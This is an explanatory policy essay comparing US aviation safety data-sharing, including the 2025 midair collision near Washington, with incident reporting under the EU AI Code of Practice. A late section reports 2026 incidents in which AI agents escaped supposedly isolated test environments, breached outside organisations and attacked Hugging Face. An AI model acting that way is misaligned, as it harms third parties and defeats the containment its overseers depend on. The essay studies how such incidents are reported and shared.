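Better evidence would link a particular measure to the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. If terrain-warning equipment works, crashes into terrain should become rare among aircraft that carry it, while other kinds of accident continue at about the same rate. A general trend towards safer flying would be less likely to produce that pattern.

The evidence that terrain warning systems keep crews from flying into terrain is very good. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2009), no aircraft with a working system had crashed this way by early 2009. The comparison with unequipped aircraft is imperfect, because airlines that install new equipment early may be more careful in other ways. But studies of past crashes had predicted that the equipment would prevent nearly all of them, so coincidence is unlikely.

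Turbulence is a useful second case because CAST's measures against it were mostly advice, training and cabin procedures. The measures began in 2003, and Matthews wrote in AeroSafety World that they "appear to have reduced turbulence accidents". These accidents rarely kill anyone, so they barely affect fatality risk, but they are common enough to count.

The NTSB's figures for all accidents, fatal or not, fit his account. Airlines had 4.5 accidents per million departures in 1998–2003 and 2.9 in 2004–08, a fall of about 35 per cent. There were 294 accidents in the first period and 159 in the second, too many for chance to be a plausible explanation of the fall. The split slightly favours his account because 2003, a bad year, is in the first period, and the figures don't isolate turbulence. Still, this fall came when CAST's measures were taking effect, unlike the fall in the airlines' fatal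 accidents.

Evidence of this kind is much thinner for the rest of CAST's programme. A bulletin urging airlines to cover certain topics in training may well have prevented a crash, but nobody can identify which flight would have crashed without it. CAST's own estimates don't provide independent evidence, because CAST chose the measures. It would help to compare airlines that adopted a measure early with similar airlines that adopted it late, counting unsafe approaches or false warnings instead of crashes. ASIAS probably holds enough data for this, but its confidentiality rules would make an outside study difficult.

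### Colgan Air and the 2010 law

The period in the FAA's claim ends in 2008, before the Colgan Air crash of February 2009 killed all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. On the FAA's newer measure, the rate rose from 0.4 deaths per 100 million people on board in fiscal 2008 to 6.7 in 2009, then fell to 0.3 in 2010 (FAA's *FY 2012 Portfolio of Goals*). Because one crash can dominate the annual figure, the rate rose about 17-fold without a matching rise in the danger of flying. The rate also understates the risk in years without such a crash.

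Colgan was also a loss-of-control accident. The crew let the aircraft slow down too much, and the captain pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. CAST had been working on loss of control since 1999. That work had not reached the Colgan crew, though one crash doesn't prove that it failed.

Congress responded with a law rather than relying on voluntary agreement alone. The law, passed in August 2010, required every airline pilot to hold the highest grade of licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until then, a co-pilot could qualify with as few as 190 hours, according to the Air Line Pilots Association's *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety*. The law also required the FAA to write new rules on pilot fatigue and stall training, and to make airlines adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. The FAA says all 70 scheduled airlines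 had such a system by its March 2018 deadline.

The fatigue rules cover the same subject as the crew rest proposal that failed CAST's ranking in 2001. Congress ordered the FAA to write the rules in 2010, after a crash.

Some people dispute that the new licence requirement was the right remedy. Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours, so a 1,500-hour minimum alone would not have kept them out of the cockpit. The pilots' union calls the tougher standards "one of the most profound safety improvements", but its members also benefit when it is harder to become a pilot.

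The years after 2010 were even safer. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) gives a rate of one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours. By then, CAST, the pooled data and the new legal duties were all in effect. The union credits both CAST and the tougher standards, and the accident record isn't enough to separate their effects.

### The goal for 2025

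CAST's second goal was to cut fatality risk by another 50 per cent between 2010 and 2025. Scheduled US airlines had no fatal accidents in 2010, so the starting point has to be an estimate of the underlying risk rather than that year's deaths. Without that estimate, nobody outside CAST can work out whether it met the goal.

The FAA had a separate goal that is easier to check. It aimed to halve the death rate from an average of 8.88 per 100 million people on board in 1997–2006 to 4.4 by 2025. The FAA was well ahead of this target until the final year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Performance Plan* (2025) records a rate of 0.0 for fiscal 2024.

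Then came the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people. The FAA's definition counts everyone who dies as a result of an airline accident, including those in the helicopter. To keep the rate down to 4.4 after 67 deaths, airlines would have needed to carry:

**67 ÷ 4.4 × 100 million = 1.52 billion people**

The FAA almost certainly missed its target for fiscal 2025. Meeting it would have required airlines to carry twice as many people as in fiscal 2009, when the 50 deaths in the Colgan crash and the rate of 6.7 deaths per 100 million people imply a total of about 750 million. If airlines carried about one billion people in fiscal 2025, a reasonable round number, the rate was again 6.7, and any other airline deaths that year would push it higher.

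This is an unofficial estimate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) gives no performance results for the year, which it attributes to the change of administration and its priorities.

A single year's death rate, whether high or zero, is weak evidence of how safe the system had become. If a billion people flew each year for ten years and the collision caused the only deaths, the rate would be about 0.7, far below the target. It is more useful to ask whether the FAA and the airlines already had the data to foresee the collision.

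## Whether shared data leads to action, tested by the 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. PSA Airlines, which flew the jet, was a member of ASIAS. The FAA ran the control tower and kept several databases that recorded close encounters around the airport. The risk of a collision was harder to remove than the false terrain warnings that ASIAS had helped to reduce, because removing it meant moving a military helicopter route or landing fewer aircraft.

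The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River on which helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet beside the airport. The jet was landing on runway 33, and aircraft landing there pass just above the route. A helicopter at its maximum height had at most 75 feet of clearance from a landing aircraft, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). Crews check on the ground that their altimeters are accurate to within 75 feet. A helicopter could therefore pass that check, appear to be at the right height and still be level with a jet.

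The main protection against a collision was visual separation, in which a pilot sees the other aircraft and agrees to keep clear of it. That night the helicopter was flying above the maximum height allowed, and its crew failed to avoid the jet.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decisions first among the causes. The FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB also blamed the helicopter crew, an overworked tower team, heavy reliance on visual separation, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. It cited the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

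### What the records contained

The NTSB reviewed the reports and radar data that existed before the collision. The two most relevant FAA systems are ARIA, which automatically searches air traffic data for risky situations, and PDARS, which stores radar tracks that analysts can search. The Air Traffic Organization in the table is the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control.

| Signal | What it counts | Period | Number | Who could see it |
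|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85, or about 18 a year | The pilots' own airlines and ASIAS; the Air Traffic Organization had limited access |
| Collision-avoidance alerts | Automatic instructions to a crew to avoid another aircraft, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month | ASIAS, which did not monitor them; airlines, for their own flights; the Air Traffic Organization, in part |
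| ARIA encounters | An aeroplane and a helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month | The Air Traffic Organization; ASIAS, which did not monitor them |
| PDARS encounters | A helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an aeroplane using the airport | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 a month | The Air Traffic Organization, which did not track them |

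Nobody should add these numbers together, because the periods differ and one event may appear in several rows. They also describe very different levels of danger. FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* refers to more than 15,000 "near misses", which is the ARIA figure added up over 39 months. But a nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, and many of those flights were probably never in danger. Only 85 encounters, about one in 180, came within 200 feet vertically and 1,500 feet sideways. (These are not the 85 pilot reports. The numbers just happen to match.)

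The PDARS figure is a better guide to real danger, since 500 feet is close by any standard. The website FlightLogic gives a total of 348 such encounters between 2018 and February 2025. A rate of 5.6 a month would produce that total in about 62 months, but the period is 86 months long, so the monthly average may cover only months with usable data. The monthly rate is more reliable because it comes directly from the investigators.

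Collision-avoidance alerts have the opposite weakness, because the equipment suppresses these instructions close to the ground. The jet's crew could not have received one in the final moments before the collision, and the count of 15 a month probably misses other encounters at the same low height. The count also isn't explicitly limited to alerts caused by helicopters.

Price (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that 49 per cent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded its altitude limits at least once. This may be the most informative figure. There was so little room between the route and the approach that an analyst who had seen this figure would hardly have needed a count of near misses.

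The FAA has a partial defence, because it had no standard definition of "too close". An analyst who found 390 encounters a month in Washington could not easily have told whether that was unusual for a busy airport. Even after the collision, ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, and the NTSB set up a separate group under Jana Price to reconcile them. But investigators published the ARIA counts in March 2025, within six weeks of the collision, so the work was not especially difficult once somebody had a reason to do it.

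### How the warnings failed to produce a change

ASIAS could obtain the ARIA encounters and the alerts that ground receivers had picked up, but nobody there actively monitored either. Its members chose what it studied, so a hazard at one airport could go unstudied for years, even though it appeared in the data, if no member had proposed it.

PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and the alerts in its own flight recordings. According to the NTSB, PSA had no access to the PDARS or ARIA data, so it saw only a small part of the pattern. It often reviewed alerts months after the event, and it relied on the FAA or a confidential sharing programme to learn which aircraft had set them off. Its safety staff did not identify a heightened risk of collision at the airport.

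The Army did not take part in ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or routinely use what the FAA made public. It had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew too high on the route. Its reporting system contained no reports of near midair collisions in the area, and pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident.

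Part of the reason was staffing. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The Army had orders to start monitoring flight data but no money for it.

Helicopter crews could also be involved in a close call without knowing it. If a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment sets off an alert in a jet, only the jet's crew hears it. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. When one operator learned that its helicopters had been setting off alerts, it changed its procedures. That is only one operator, but it suggests that passing on the information could have reduced the risk.

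The Air Traffic Organization had the most complete information, with access to nearly all of these sources. Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA generated 874 reports of potentially risky operations around the airport, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Not all 874 were necessarily that serious, but pilots and controllers were reporting close calls throughout the period. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter on an approved route could pass very close to a jet without anyone breaking a rule, as long as its pilot had correctly agreed to keep clear. The reviewers also didn't normally look for voluntary reports about the same event, from which they might have learned how frightening it was.

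Controllers in the tower had identified the hazard. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a working group of controllers then proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport. In later years the group made further recommendations to move the route. Members recalled that senior management gave them little explanation of why the recommendations were not adopted.

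The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to make pilots more alert in the riskiest places. There is some evidence that staff used safety reports to choose the hotspots. One of them was where the aircraft later collided. The FAA rejected the idea because hotspots "are associated with ground or surface movement" and did not fit its specification for that kind of chart.

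The reporting system partly worked. People reported close calls, and the controllers closest to the problem identified where a collision was likely and proposed a remedy. But the managers who received the proposal did not have to accept it or, apparently, give reasons for refusing.

### Missing members or too much secrecy

Supporters of ASIAS can argue that the collision shows the need for a larger pool of shared data. One of the two aircraft belonged to the Army, which contributed no data, and the airline operating the other contributed data but could not see the radar data. An Army representative said at the NTSB's hearing that it would be valuable to know when Army helicopters had set off alerts. If the Army had been a member, it might have learned this years earlier.

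That is probably true, but it explains only part of the failure. ASIAS already had access to records of hundreds of encounters a month but did not monitor them. The Army's flight data would also have gone unexamined unless someone had taken responsibility for watching this airport.

Critics can argue that confidentiality kept the risk from people who would have acted. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia asked in March 2025, "What were they doing with the information", according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025). He and Virginia's other senator had objected in 2024 when Congress allowed ten more flights a day at the airport, though the extra flights had not begun when the aircraft collided. Members of Congress probably voted without knowing how often helicopters came close to jets there, and a published count would have given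 the two senators a much stronger argument.

The secrecy that protects pilots' reports may have made the risk harder for outsiders to see, but promises of confidentiality to airlines don't explain the worst omission. ARIA and PDARS rely on radar and other surveillance data that the FAA holds itself, so the FAA could have counted how often helicopters passed within 500 feet of an aeroplane, or how often they flew above 200 feet, without pilots' reports or airlines' confidential records.

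The collision therefore does little to weaken the argument for keeping airlines' records with a trusted third party, but it does more to weaken the claim that sharing data leads to action. Neither ASIAS nor the controllers had the power to move a helicopter route. The officials who had that power either didn't look at the data or weren't persuaded by the people who knew the airspace.

### The FAA as both regulator and operator

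The route served helicopters, including the Army's, and endangered airline passengers and crews, so airlines had good reason to want it moved. Leaving it in place was therefore not regulatory capture by the airlines, at least in any simple sense.

Airlines may have contributed less directly. The NTSB listed an unsustainable rate of arrivals and airlines' scheduling practices among the contributing factors. Congress had added 64 flights a day since 2000, despite objections from the local airport authorities. To handle the traffic, controllers sent some arrivals to runway 33, which put more jets above Route 4, and relied on pilots to keep their aircraft apart. Investigators heard that a "make it work" attitude had become routine in the tower. Pressure for more flights therefore made the hazard worse, but much of it came through Congress and the airport's schedule. Nothing suggests that airlines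 persuaded the FAA to ignore the helicopters.

The FAA's more serious conflict of interest was that it supervised its own air traffic service. If it had moved the route, it would have been admitting that it had put the route in a dangerous place. Reducing arrivals would have meant conceding that its controllers could not handle the traffic. The office that the FAA set up in 2004 to oversee air traffic control independently was still part of the agency.

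The FAA required more openness about hazards from airlines than from itself. Its regulations require an airline that finds a hazard it can't fix to notify others who could address it. The Air Traffic Organization's order on local hazards didn't require it to involve anyone outside, and limited participation to FAA managers and union representatives.

Its employees also had reason to keep quiet. Some told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would not speak to them until her retirement was final. She described events that staff should have reported but didn't. The investigators also complained that the FAA had repeatedly failed to give them promised information. Controllers at the Washington tower, however, said they felt comfortable using the confidential reporting programme, and they filed about 40 reports a year between 2011 and 2023.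 Their main difficulty seems to have been getting a response.

A later study supports much of this. In November 2026, a committee that Congress had asked to examine the airspace found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes worked. According to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, the FAA often corrected departures from procedure without asking what caused them. The FAA reviewers who read the ARIA reports had done much the same. The Army's own investigation, released in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

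### Recommendations on data

The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations in early 2026, 33 of them to the FAA. Three ideas deal directly with the failure to use data.

The first is a public database of close encounters and their locations, with an objective definition of what counts as one. Anyone could then compare airports and see whether a problem was growing. The FAA could build most of it from radar tracks, so it wouldn't need to publish pilots' confidential reports. The definition would have to be narrower than ARIA's, which would hide the dangerous cases among thousands of harmless ones.

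Second, the FAA should promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or a collision-avoidance alert, while the records still exist. Helicopter operators were unaware of the alerts they caused, and prompt notice would fix that. It would also be fairly easy, since the FAA would be telling people about their own flights.

Third, the Transportation Department's Inspector General should audit how air traffic facilities manage safety and share data, and publish the results. The FAA would then have to ensure those facilities work with all the relevant outside organisations. An outside audit makes sense for an agency that was supervising itself, but earlier audits suggest the FAA may not act on the findings. It agreed in 2013 to give its inspectors national trends from ASIAS, and in 2021 it still hadn't done so.

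The board also asked for an independent panel on safety culture in the Air Traffic Organization. It asked the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data and to find out why its pilots don't file reports.

### What the FAA had done by December 2026

In December 2025, a month before the NTSB announced its findings, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency would replace its separate safety management systems with a single one. The plan includes a new Safety Integration Office and one process for assessing risk across the FAA. This could help because a warning from a control tower would no longer have to stay within the Air Traffic Organization. But the plan keeps the decision within the FAA, and the NTSB still wanted the outside audit and the panel.

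The FAA acted faster on the airspace. It restricted helicopters near the airport soon after the collision and later made restrictions permanent. Route 4 is now obsolete. The FAA also required military helicopters there to broadcast their position (FAA, 2025). Since the collision, it has used radar data to look for similar conflicts elsewhere. By September 2026, it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four of six major cities.

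In September 2026 the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The board uses that rating when an agency disagrees with a recommendation, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. Its public comments singled out only one of the 11, on equipment called ADS-B In, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. The table shows the status of the recommendations most relevant to shared data, with ADS-B In for comparison.

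| Recommendation | Addressed to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public database of close encounters (A-26-37) | FAA | Press reports do not give its rating; the FAA has used radar data for its own route reviews |
| Prompt notice to those involved (A-26-38) | FAA | Press reports do not give its rating |
| Audit of air traffic safety management and data sharing (A-26-56) | Inspector General | No published result reported; a separate safety audit was announced in August 2025 |
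| Action on the audit's results (A-26-39) | FAA | Depends on the audit |
| Independent panel on safety culture (A-26-55) | Transportation Department | No published result reported |
| Monitoring of helicopter flight data (A-26-45) | Army | No completed programme reported |
| ADS-B In on aircraft in busy airspace (A-26-31) | FAA | Rated unacceptable; Congress is negotiating a requirement |

Some of the original problems remained in November 2026. The National Academies committee reported that tower controllers had assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four recent days of operations, the same fault it had found in recordings from the night of the collision. The FAA had also inserted the word "should" before every altitude on the helicopter chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitudes optional. Its agreement with the Army, still dated 2007, treated them as binding. AIN's account suggests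 that the FAA had changed the documents without checking what controllers were doing or whether the documents were consistent with each other.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress has concentrated on equipment. Aircraft in busy airspace already have to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts, shows crews nearby traffic and warns them if another aircraft gets too close. The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the system could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

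In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require it. The Pentagon then withdrew its support over the bill's requirements for military aircraft, and the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. In April 2026 the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10.

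Leaders of the two transportation committees announced an agreement in principle on 17 November 2026. The agreement would require civilian aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to also carry ADS-B In, but the rules for military aircraft remained unsettled, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that lawmakers were trying to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations, so the final law may also deal with data sharing. As of early December 2026, there was no final bill.

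ADS-B In would have been useful that night as a last defence, because it warns two crews that they are about to collide. But it does not make officials notice that aircraft keep coming close to each other in the same place.

The Army wanted to resume helicopter training near the airport as early as 1 December. After senators and the NTSB objected, it postponed the flights and was considering January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Bedford told a House hearing that the FAA had not received a formal request and would carry out a safety review when it received one.

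## Whether the EU Code produces shared hazard analysis

The FAA held records that would have shown how often helicopters and jets came close to each other near Washington. It is less clear whether anyone holds comparable records about AI models from several companies. The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers only the most capable models, requires signatories to report to the AI Office, sometimes within days. It does much less to share that information with other companies, which may have the same problem.

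### What companies send to the AI Office

The *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group) requires companies to produce three main kinds of document. In a framework, a company explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. In a model report, it describes one model, gives the results of its safety tests and justifies releasing it. The third kind is a report on a serious incident.

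| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before the model's release |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of approval; at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
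| First incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved |
| Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

A company must file its first incident report within two days if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines also apply if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

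The AI Office receives model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Each report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from every relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Officials can therefore check some of the evidence behind a company's scores.

EU regulators do not approve the model in advance. A company can deliver its framework as late as about a week before release and its full model report up to three weeks after. If it delays the full report, it must send an interim one at release with its reasons for going ahead.

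The chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company doesn't have to report every near miss. But it must update its model report if a near miss seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and it must describe any related pattern of near misses when it reports a serious incident. So the AI Office will often learn of near misses only after a serious incident, while ASIAS mostly collects records of flights that ended safely.

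### What competitors, researchers and the public learn

Other signatories do not receive these reports. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover what companies send to the AI Office under the chapter. In a recital, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and accept that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about risks. But none of the chapter's ten commitments requires a company to tell a competitor about an incident.

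The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a company identifying risks to consider serious incidents and near misses involving "similar models", which may belong to its competitors. The company must also reassess its own framework if such an event suggests that one of its models is unsafe. Yet it may know about competitors' incidents only from what it reads in the news or hears privately. Signatories must consider any relevant information they receive from the AI Office or its scientific panel, but the chapter does not require either body to share any.

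The public sees less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary of a model report if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The commitments don't require them to publish incident reports.

Outside researchers have stronger rights. After release, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

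An evaluator with access to several companies' models could find a weakness they share and publish it without waiting for the companies to agree. ASIAS gives outsiders nothing comparable. But the evaluator would see only the finished models, not the companies' internal records of what went wrong during development or testing.

### How closely this resembles ASIAS

| Feature | ASIAS | The Code | Equivalent? |
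|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Flight recordings and employees' reports from ordinary flights | Samples from safety tests and details of serious incidents | Partial |
| Common definitions | Shared measures for some known risks, though none for aircraft flying "too close" | Shared definitions of terms such as "near miss", but each company sets its own risk tiers | Partial |
| Neutral custodian | MITRE, which cannot fine an airline | None; reports go to the AI Office, which can fine a provider | None |
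| Protection from penalties | Members may not use the pooled data to punish | Reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but the AI Office may still act on a report | None |
| Cross-company studies | Directed studies of a single hazard | No commitment to carry them out | None |
| Feedback to participants | Benchmarks, study results and closed meetings | Companies must consider what the AI Office sends them, if it sends anything | Partial |

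A company reports incidents to the authority that can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies will probably report what the chapter clearly requires, since hiding it could also be expensive. They have little reason to volunteer an embarrassing event that falls below the threshold.

The Southwest case is a reason not to copy aviation's leniency in full, and the AI Office would lose much of its leverage if reporting gave providers immunity. ASIAS avoids some of this conflict by keeping its pooled data separate from the FAA's ordinary enforcement. The Code could make a similar separation by having providers send compulsory reports of serious incidents to the AI Office and voluntary reports of lesser events to another body.

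The existing arrangement has one advantage over ASIAS. The AI Office holds every signatory's reports with company names attached and doesn't need a board of companies to approve each analysis. If three incident reports described the same failure, the Office could ask the other companies whether they had seen it, then circulate a summary that named no company.

Such a study would still lack an important figure. In an invented example, two companies each report three occasions on which a model got out of a test environment. One ran 1,000 similar tests and the other ran 100:

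**3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%; 3 ÷ 100 = 3%**

If two companies report the same number of incidents but the second ran a tenth as many comparable tests, its incident rate is ten times higher. Their incident reports would still look the same, because the information required by the Code's Safety and Security chapter does not include the number of comparable tests. ASIAS, the US aviation data-sharing program, can calculate rates because it has recordings of ordinary flights as well as those where something went wrong.

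### The testing incidents of 2026

Models from several AI companies reached real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The dates of the two best-documented cases come from OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
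| April | The earliest of the tests in which Anthropic's models breached outside organisations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 9 October | Virkkunen also cites incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta |

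Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. It describes OpenAI's case as an escape from a closed test environment. Test isolation failed in both cases, but these accounts don't show that the two companies used the same contractor or setup.

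Much less is clear about Google DeepMind and Meta. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen mentioned them, along with independent organisations that evaluate models, in a speech to the AI Office's scientific panel. One outside evaluator may therefore have worked for more than one of the companies, but this is a guess, and her grouping of the incidents is not evidence that they had a common cause.

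It is also unclear when the companies learned of one another's incidents. The attack on Hugging Face became public on 16 July and Anthropic's breaches on 30 July, so competitors could have known about them from those dates. They may have heard earlier through private channels.

The dates suggest that a working pool might have helped. The first of Anthropic's incidents came about three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed it at once and warned the others that a supposedly isolated test was online, they could have checked their own tests before July. But Anthropic may not have noticed it, in which case it could not have warned them.

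Through joint analysis, analysts could also follow up one confirmed case by asking every member to search its old test records for the same fault, much as ASIAS analysts did with false terrain warnings. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, so publicity may have prompted a similar search. If so, that search happened only because the victim of the first attack had gone public.

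### Whether the rules cover tests

If the chapter applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had five days from 20 July, until 25 July, to report it to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign the Code, so only the AI Act's more general duty to report serious incidents could apply to it.

Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the rules would not be applied during testing but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the rule in much the same way in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP article in The New Indian Express. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, disagree. They say the current rules do not cover research, testing or development,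 which leaves Europeans unprotected.

The Commission's reading would cover the most harmful cases, but it is a poor basis for finding hazards early. Suppose a model gets past one barrier in a test and a second barrier stops it. Nothing outside the company is affected, so the rules would not apply on this reading. Yet this is the sort of event other companies would most want to hear about, because it reveals a weakness before anyone is harmed.

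Signatories may have accepted more than this. The chapter refers to managing risk along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and uses the same phrase for tracking serious incidents. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so a company could argue that the Code can't extend the Act to cover tests. The Commission and the companies may end up in court over this.

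### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so he probably saw some of the requests. He writes that supervision had been "very cooperative" until the requests, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

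The office also asked how companies monitor their models after release. The companies it asked about training data and copyright had not taken part in its informal talks on compliance. If the answers to a request are insufficient, the office can then do its own evaluation of a model.

The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the testing incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

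These requests may not have been new. Virkkunen said they covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the safety requests in August. But Punto Informatico says they followed the scientific panel's advice, so they might have come after the panel met on 9 October. Either way, the AI Office was asking each company about its own conduct, and it has not announced a joint study of why test environments failed.

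By the time of AFP's article, the Commission had sent more than 30 requests. Regnier said they had already forced companies to hand over information, but he would not give details. Some secrecy is normal in an investigation that may lead to a fine, but it also means that another company with the same weakness learns nothing from the answers.

The AI Office has opened new channels for people outside the companies' management. Employees and contractors can report concerns anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. The inbox largely follows the chapter chairs' recommendation for a dedicated whistleblower channel, and could bring in reports of near misses that a company would prefer not to disclose.

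Staffing may limit how much the office can do with what it receives. AFP reports that it employs around 125 people. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute copy of the chapter, the chairs supported a team of 200 for the whole Act, including 100 in the unit responsible for AI safety. They wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Officials may also struggle to get access to a model. According to AFP, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders.

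The chairs wanted the Commission to set up regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027. Accounts of the AI Office's first months of enforcement mention no revision of the Code, although the incidents exposed at least one question a revision could settle, namely when a failed test has to be reported.

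### Three bodies that could pool the evidence

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which already brings officials and companies together. Most signatories have chosen to join, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Civil society groups can't join, because only signatories of the Code are eligible.

The Taskforce's work on applying the Code consistently may produce the shared definitions needed to pool safety data. But companies could attend its meetings without describing any failed tests, and the Taskforce is not known to have published any hazard analysis. Candid discussion would also be awkward because the body that chairs the Taskforce can fine the participating companies.

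The scientific panel is more independent. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, its 60 independent experts support the AI Office and national authorities. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, helped to draft the Code. Virkkunen met the panel in October, and the panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, the first that members attended in person (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

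If the panel could see companies' incident reports, it could compare them and publish general findings, which the Code would require signatories to take into account. So far the panel's visible role has been to advise on enforcement. Companies are not members and have no reason to treat it as a confidential forum, so the panel would depend on what the AI Office could obtain and was allowed to share.

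The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to pooling evidence. It is an industry-supported non-profit with six members, namely Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole (2026)). In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting round their safeguards;
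- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including skill at cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

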